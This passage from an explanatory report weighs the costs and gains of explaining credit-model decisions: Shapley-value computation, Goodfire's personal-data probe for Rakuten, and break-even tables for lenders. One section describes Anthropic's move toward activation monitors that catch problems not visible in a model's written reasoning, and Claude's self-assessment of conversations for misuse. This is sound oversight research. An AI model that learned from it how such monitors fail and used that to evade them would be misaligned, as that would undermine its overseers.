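Related tools have different trade-offs. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, which would let an analyst ask whether they contain an applicant's nationality. However, this training needs examples with known answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens and an improved version of it. The lens uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. This takes far less computation than generating paragraphs, but it gives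 only separate words.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has better access to its own models than any customer will, so its view of these tools is informative. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that its interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that don't show in a model's written reasoning.

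Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Anthropic has used its tool for translating activations into text to audit models before release, but in May 2026 it considered the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* from December 2025.

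Like a debugging tool, a monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a reviewer examines each conversation it flags before acting. The reasons in a letter to a refused applicant get no such review, so a tool that its developer uses only as an additional check is a poor source of reasons for individual decisions.

### Finding personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented commercial use of these methods is detecting personal data. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system the two companies built in 2025. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and reads each message. The dictionary turns the copy's activations into features, and a random forest uses them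 to decide whether each token is personal data. Goodfire calls such a classifier a probe.

Rakuten could not use its customers' real data for training, so Goodfire trained the probe on artificial messages and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The probe that used dictionary features lost less of its accuracy on real messages than probes that used the raw activations.

Goodfire also compared the probe with language models that were asked to find the personal data themselves, which is called using a model as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B, the model inside the probe, had an F1 score of 51% as a judge, against 96% for the probe. Larger models were about as good as the probe but cost more to run, roughly 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini and 500 times as much for Claude Opus 4.1. (Another Goodfire page gives the range as 15 to 500.) These figures exclude the cost of training the dictionary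 and the probe.

The jump from 51% to 96% overstates the benefit of access to the model's internals, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the judge had only instructions. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire trained on the same task in the ordinary way. It found as many items of personal data as the probe when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when a partial match was enough. An ordinary classifier would therefore have done at least as well on this one task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so publishing this unfavourable comparison makes the rest of its account more believable.

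Goodfire argues that the probe is easier to extend than DeBERTa. Once Llama is processing every message, adding another probe for, say, medical information takes little training data and adds almost nothing to the running cost. With DeBERTa, the firm would have to retrain the classifier without making it worse at its existing task, or run a second one. The probe's features could also show whether it relies on something irrelevant. Goodfire says these features are easy to interpret but doesn't report results on this.

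The system uses the activations of a separate model to classify messages, and doesn't explain any output of Rakuten's agents. Its success is evidence that activations contain commercially useful information, but not that firms can get faithful explanations from them.

Using a model as a judge also now takes less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after responding. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the classifier's labels, not verified cases of misuse.

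Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce a lot of work. If the stronger classifier would flag 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would catch 78 of them and flag about 1,000 others. Each flag comes with a one-sentence explanation. It has the same weakness as any other reason a model gives for its own output, but a reviewer can check it against the conversation.

A lender that wants to detect one thing in its letters, such as mentions of illness, should start by testing a small trained classifier and a prompted judge on letters that staff have labelled. A probe is worth considering when the lender needs a dozen such detectors, runs its own open model, and has too many letters to afford running a large model on each one again.

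## Adding up the costs and the gains

To judge whether explanations are worth the money, a lender should compare the full cost of explaining a black-box model with the gain from using that model instead of the best glass-box model. The full cost includes more than running the explanation tool.

| Cost | What the lender pays for | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Running the model on altered cases | Slow models, many features, large reference groups |
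| Delay | Applicants and staff waiting for an explanation | Decisions made online or during a phone call |
| Engineering | Choosing references, grouping features, wording letters, storing results | New products and data sources |
| Validation | Testing whether the explanations are faithful | Every retraining of the model |
| Staff training | Teaching developers and loan officers to read the output | Staff turnover |
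| Wrong explanations | Complaints, repeat reviews, lost customers, legal action | Many refusals, a high error rate |

Researchers have measured in detail how much computation these tools use, though mostly for methods they developed themselves. There are few measurements of the other costs, so a lender has to estimate them from its own payroll and complaint records.

### Why exact Shapley values can be slow

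Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every set of features, unless a shortcut gives the same answer. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a shortcut exists.

If features are independent, computing Shapley values is provably as hard as computing the model's average output. The loan example shows why a fast way to get Shapley values also gives a fast way to get the average. With all eight types of applicant as references, the refused applicant's values are 12.5, 15 and 2.5, which add up to 30. Subtracting this from her risk of 60 gives the average risk, 30. To show the reverse, the proof computes the average several times with different probabilities for the features, then solves a set of linear equations for the sums in the Shapley formula.

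The average prediction is easy to compute for a linear model, by inserting each feature's average value, and for a decision tree, by multiplying the probabilities along each path. But for a logistic regression that outputs a probability, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, and no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The log-odds are a weighted sum, so their Shapley values are easy to compute. A lender can therefore have a readable model whose exact Shapley values are hard to compute in percentage points.

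Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended this analysis to other versions of SHAP. For trees, and for tree ensembles that output a number, the marginal version takes polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than a time that doubles with every feature. The marginal version is hard to compute for neural networks, even with a single reference case. It is also hard for tree ensembles that output only a class, such as "refuse", where TreeSHAP's tree-by-tree shortcut doesn't work because the output is the winner of a vote. A lender with boosted trees should therefore explain the score rather than the decision. The conditional version is hard to compute even for one tree when the lender takes the probabilities directly from past records.

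These results concern the worst case, and a neural network with three features is still easy to explain exactly. But they show why a general tool has to approximate, while one written for tree models often doesn't.

The tree programs are also still getting faster. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use another way to write a Shapley value:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Bᵢ(p) dp

Bᵢ(p) is the average effect of adding feature i when every other feature is present with probability p. In the loan example with the problem-free reference, adding debt raises the risk by 10 points, plus another 20 if the late payment is present. Its average effect is therefore 10 + 20p. The average of this over p from 0 to 1 is 20, the same Shapley value as before. For real trees, the program reaches the limit of the computer's precision with only eight values of p.

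On 12 XGBoost models, the new TreeSHAP implementation was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the older one on an ordinary processor. For a model with 1,000 trees up to 16 splits deep and 14 features from census data, explaining the predictions for 1,000 people took 1.3 seconds instead of 7.8. Lenders can get the faster method by updating their software, since XGBoost's release notes for version 3.3.0 (June 17, 2026) list it as the new TreeSHAP implementation. However, it computes the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which can give different explanations for two trees that always make the same predictions, so the interventional version is safer for letters to applicants.

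### What the shortcuts give up

Sampling reduces accuracy. Random error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) measured how many feature sets various methods needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, while a method that pairs each random order of features with its reverse needed only 200 to 500, so a better sampling scheme can save most of the computing.

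Caching, which stores results for reuse, need not reduce accuracy. Many reference applicants take the same turns in a tree, so a program can count them in advance, calculate the attributions once for each pattern of turns, and look up the result for each new applicant. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, tested such a program on about 3 million records of network traffic, with 4.9 million reference cases and 100 trees of depth six. They estimated that the standard shap package would take eight years and that a 2022 method for graphics cards would take three months. A 2023 method took 44 minutes, and theirs took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor or 16 seconds on a graphics card.

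The preparation takes much longer for deeper trees. The number of combinations for each end point can reach 3 to the power of the tree's depth, which is 729 at depth six but 531,441 at depth 12. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes a version for deep trees that was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method at depth 12. The lender also has to repeat the preparation whenever it changes the model or the reference group.

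Nadel and Wettenstein warn that the shap package used only the first 100 rows of a larger reference set when they tested it. A lender that supplied 5,000 approved applicants sorted by date might unknowingly compare everyone with customers from a single morning.

A learned explainer does more of its computation in advance, during training. FastSHAP trains a second neural network to output Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes one run of that network. In tests by Jethani and colleagues, FastSHAP explained 1,000 pictures in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes on one dataset and 1,090 on another. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on the first dataset and 146 on the second, so it would save time after about 1,500 and 130 pictures, respectively.

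FastSHAP uses a second black-box model, the explainer, to predict the explanation. Its predictions may be least accurate for unusual applicants, who are rare in the training data, and the lender has to retrain it when the credit model changes. The explainer learns conditional values by default, so the lender should have it learn marginal ones for letters to applicants. A sensible check is to compute a few hundred explanations with a slower method, including some for unusual applicants, and compare them with the explainer's output.

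Another approach builds the explanation into the model. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small foundation model whose prediction is a sum of one contribution per feature. For 50 cases and 150 reference rows, it produced explanations in 0.06 seconds on average, while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds to produce very similar ones. Its average AUROC was 0.848, equal to that of a similar small model without explanations but below the full TabPFN v2's 0.872. A lender that wants the more accurate TabPFN v2 still needs a post-hoc tool to explain its predictions.

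Conditional Shapley values have also become faster to compute. On one dataset, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports that the running time fell from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes. The faster run used a graphics card and the slower one an ordinary processor, so the method accounts for only part of the difference.

### Explaining 40,000 refusals

Suppose a lender refuses 40,000 applicants a year and explains each refusal with a general sampling method, using 2,000 feature sets and 100 reference rows:

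40,000 × 2,000 × 100 = 8 billion model evaluations

How long this takes depends on the model. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues timed several models on the same 88,413 people. The EBM scored them in 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. The foundation models TabPFN v2 and TabICL took 642.5 and 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics card. At these speeds, the lender's job would take one machine about 2.5 hours with the EBM, 1.8 years with TabPFN v2 and 3.3 years with TabICL.

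The lender wouldn't need to run this job for the EBM, which already computes exact contributions as part of each score. The EBM can score 40,000 people in about 0.05 seconds. Boosted trees don't need the job either. Nadel and Wettenstein's estimates imply that, for 100 trees of depth six, the ordinary shap package compares about 60,000 pairs of applicants and reference cases per second. The lender has 4 million such pairs, so computing exact marginal values would take about a minute. Computing time therefore gives this lender a reason to avoid some foundation models but little reason to avoid boosted trees.

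The 3.3-year estimate is pessimistic. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran TabICL with default settings, without tuning the batches, reducing numerical precision or caching the past cases it reads. Using 500 feature sets instead of 2,000 would cut the time to about ten months, and the lender could divide the work among many machines. Sena and Azevedo's Kernel SHAP runs took 610 seconds for 50 cases. At that rate, 40,000 cases would take less than six days. But their network was small, and they chose datasets with few features because Kernel SHAP was too slow on the others.

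Conventional models can be slow to explain as well. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) reports that a SHAP calculation took 0.234 seconds for a small neural network and about 8.5 seconds for a random forest of 500 trees. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), training a 500-tree forest took 79 seconds, but explaining 100 cases took 1,129 seconds. At that rate, explaining 40,000 refusals would take more than five days. Programs designed for trees are much faster, so a lender should check which method its software uses before buying more computers.

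When someone is waiting for an explanation, the delay matters more than the total computing time. Under the same assumptions, explaining the prediction for one applicant takes 200,000 evaluations, or about a quarter of a second with the EBM and more than 40 minutes with TabICL. A lender using TabICL could prepare letters overnight, but a loan officer on the phone would have to decide without the explanation.

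### Staff time and mistakes

Even the slowest of these computing jobs may cost less than the staff who work on the explanations. The TabICL job takes about 29,000 hours on a graphics card, which comes to $29,000 at an assumed price of $1 an hour. That is less than most full-time salaries. Computing costs also fall as methods improve, but somebody still has to choose the reference group, write the reasons and investigate complaints.

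Validation is a recurring cost, because a model retrained four times a year needs four rounds of tests. Staff also need proper training, since few of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could say what the charts measured.

The cost of a wrong explanation is the hardest to estimate because a few serious cases can dominate the average. Suppose 800 wrong explanations cost a lender $400 each on average. If 790 of them cost $100 each in staff time, the other ten must cost about $24,000 each. A lender that bases its estimate on a year with few serious cases will probably set it too low.

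This average also covers only the lender's costs. An applicant who spends two years correcting the wrong problem bears most of the harm herself, and it appears in the lender's accounts only if she complains.

### An illustrative break-even

The amounts below are illustrative. Suppose a lender makes 200,000 loans a year and refuses 40,000 applicants. At the same refusal rate, its black box avoids 200 more defaults than its best glass box, and each default costs $5,000.

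| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 200 more defaults avoided, at $5,000 each | +$1,000,000 |
| Staff to run and explain the tools | −$400,000 |
| Validation | −$250,000 |
| Computing | −$50,000 |
| Remaining before mistakes | $300,000 |
| 800 wrong explanations, at $400 each | −$320,000 |
| Result | −$20,000 |

The lender loses $20,000, although only 2% of its explanations are wrong. It would break even if it avoided 204 additional defaults instead of 200, or if it gave 750 wrong explanations instead of 800. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time by half.

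| Assumption | Result if 50% lower | Result if 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Additional defaults avoided, or the loss on each | −$520,000 | +$480,000 |
| Staff | +$180,000 | −$220,000 |
| Number of wrong explanations, or the cost of each | +$140,000 | −$180,000 |
| Validation | +$105,000 | −$145,000 |
| Computing | +$5,000 | −$45,000 |

The number of additional defaults avoided and the loss on each matter most. The cost of computing matters least, though researchers have studied it far more than the other costs.

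A lender can measure the additional defaults avoided, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose it tests both models on 20,000 past loans. The black box catches 110 defaulters that the glass box misses, but misses 90 that the glass box catches. The difference is 20, with a 95% margin of error of about 28. For 200,000 loans, the range is from 80 fewer defaults avoided to 480 more, or from a loss of $1.4 million to a profit of $1.4 million. The lender should test on more loans before it spends $700,000 on tools.

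Changing the estimated cost of each wrong explanation by half has a smaller effect, but the estimate could easily be off by much more than that. The lender would make $268,000 if each wrong explanation cost $40, but lose $2.9 million if each cost $4,000. Reducing the number of wrong explanations protects the lender against this uncertainty.

The result also depends on the lender's size, because staff and validation costs don't rise in proportion to the number of loans. A lender ten times as large, with the same staff and validation costs and ten times as much of everything else, would make $5.65 million. On the same assumptions, a lender a tenth as large as the original would lose $587,000. A small lender therefore needs a much larger accuracy gap to justify the same tools.

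### Three options on the same lines

The break-even calculation leaves out the costs of using the glass box. The glass box's letters also need checks, and some will still be wrong because of mistakes in grouping or wording. The next table adds illustrative costs for the glass box and for a black box without explanations, but leaves out the ordinary cost of building and running each model.

| | Glass box | Black box with explanations | Black box without explanations |
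|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from additional defaults avoided | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Staff | −$100,000 | −$400,000 | $0 |
| Validation | −$100,000 | −$250,000 | −$150,000 |
| Computing | −$5,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Wrong explanations | −$80,000 | −$320,000 | none given |
| Result | −$285,000 | −$20,000 | $850,000, before the cost of giving no reasons |

With these figures, the explained black box is $265,000 better than the glass box, even though its result is a small loss. To be worthwhile, it now needs to avoid 147 more defaults than the glass box, instead of 204. If it avoided only 100 more, the glass box would be $235,000 better. Since EBMs roughly matched boosted trees on the public credit datasets, a lender shouldn't assume that the gap between its own models will be large enough to justify the black box.

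Some glass-box models also take longer to train. Billa and colleagues found that more expressive readable methods, including the EBM, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler ones, and that searching for the best possible small tree needed a similar amount. They call this an "interpretability tax". The extra computation usually costs little money, at least on datasets like theirs. They allowed each method at most 6,000 seconds of tuning and 300 seconds of final training on one processor core, or an hour and three-quarters in total. Analysts' time is likely to cost more, because a readable model may depend on carefully built features.

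Being able to edit a glass-box model has some value, but it doesn't always lead to a better model. With one threshold for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Editing its terms for sex and adjusting its starting value for each sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap from 12.7 points to 1.1, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The EBM's advantage was a readable record of what the researchers had changed.

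The unexplained black box has the best result in the table only because the table doesn't count the cost of refusing people without giving reasons. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, so they can't use this option for those decisions. It can be reasonable when the firm doesn't owe anyone a reason and can check the results directly, such as when choosing which customers receive a brochure. Explanations then have to justify their cost by helping developers or staff. If a lender spent $200,000 a year on a tool that only its developers used, fixing the faults they found with it would have to prevent 40 additional defaults a year to cover the cost.
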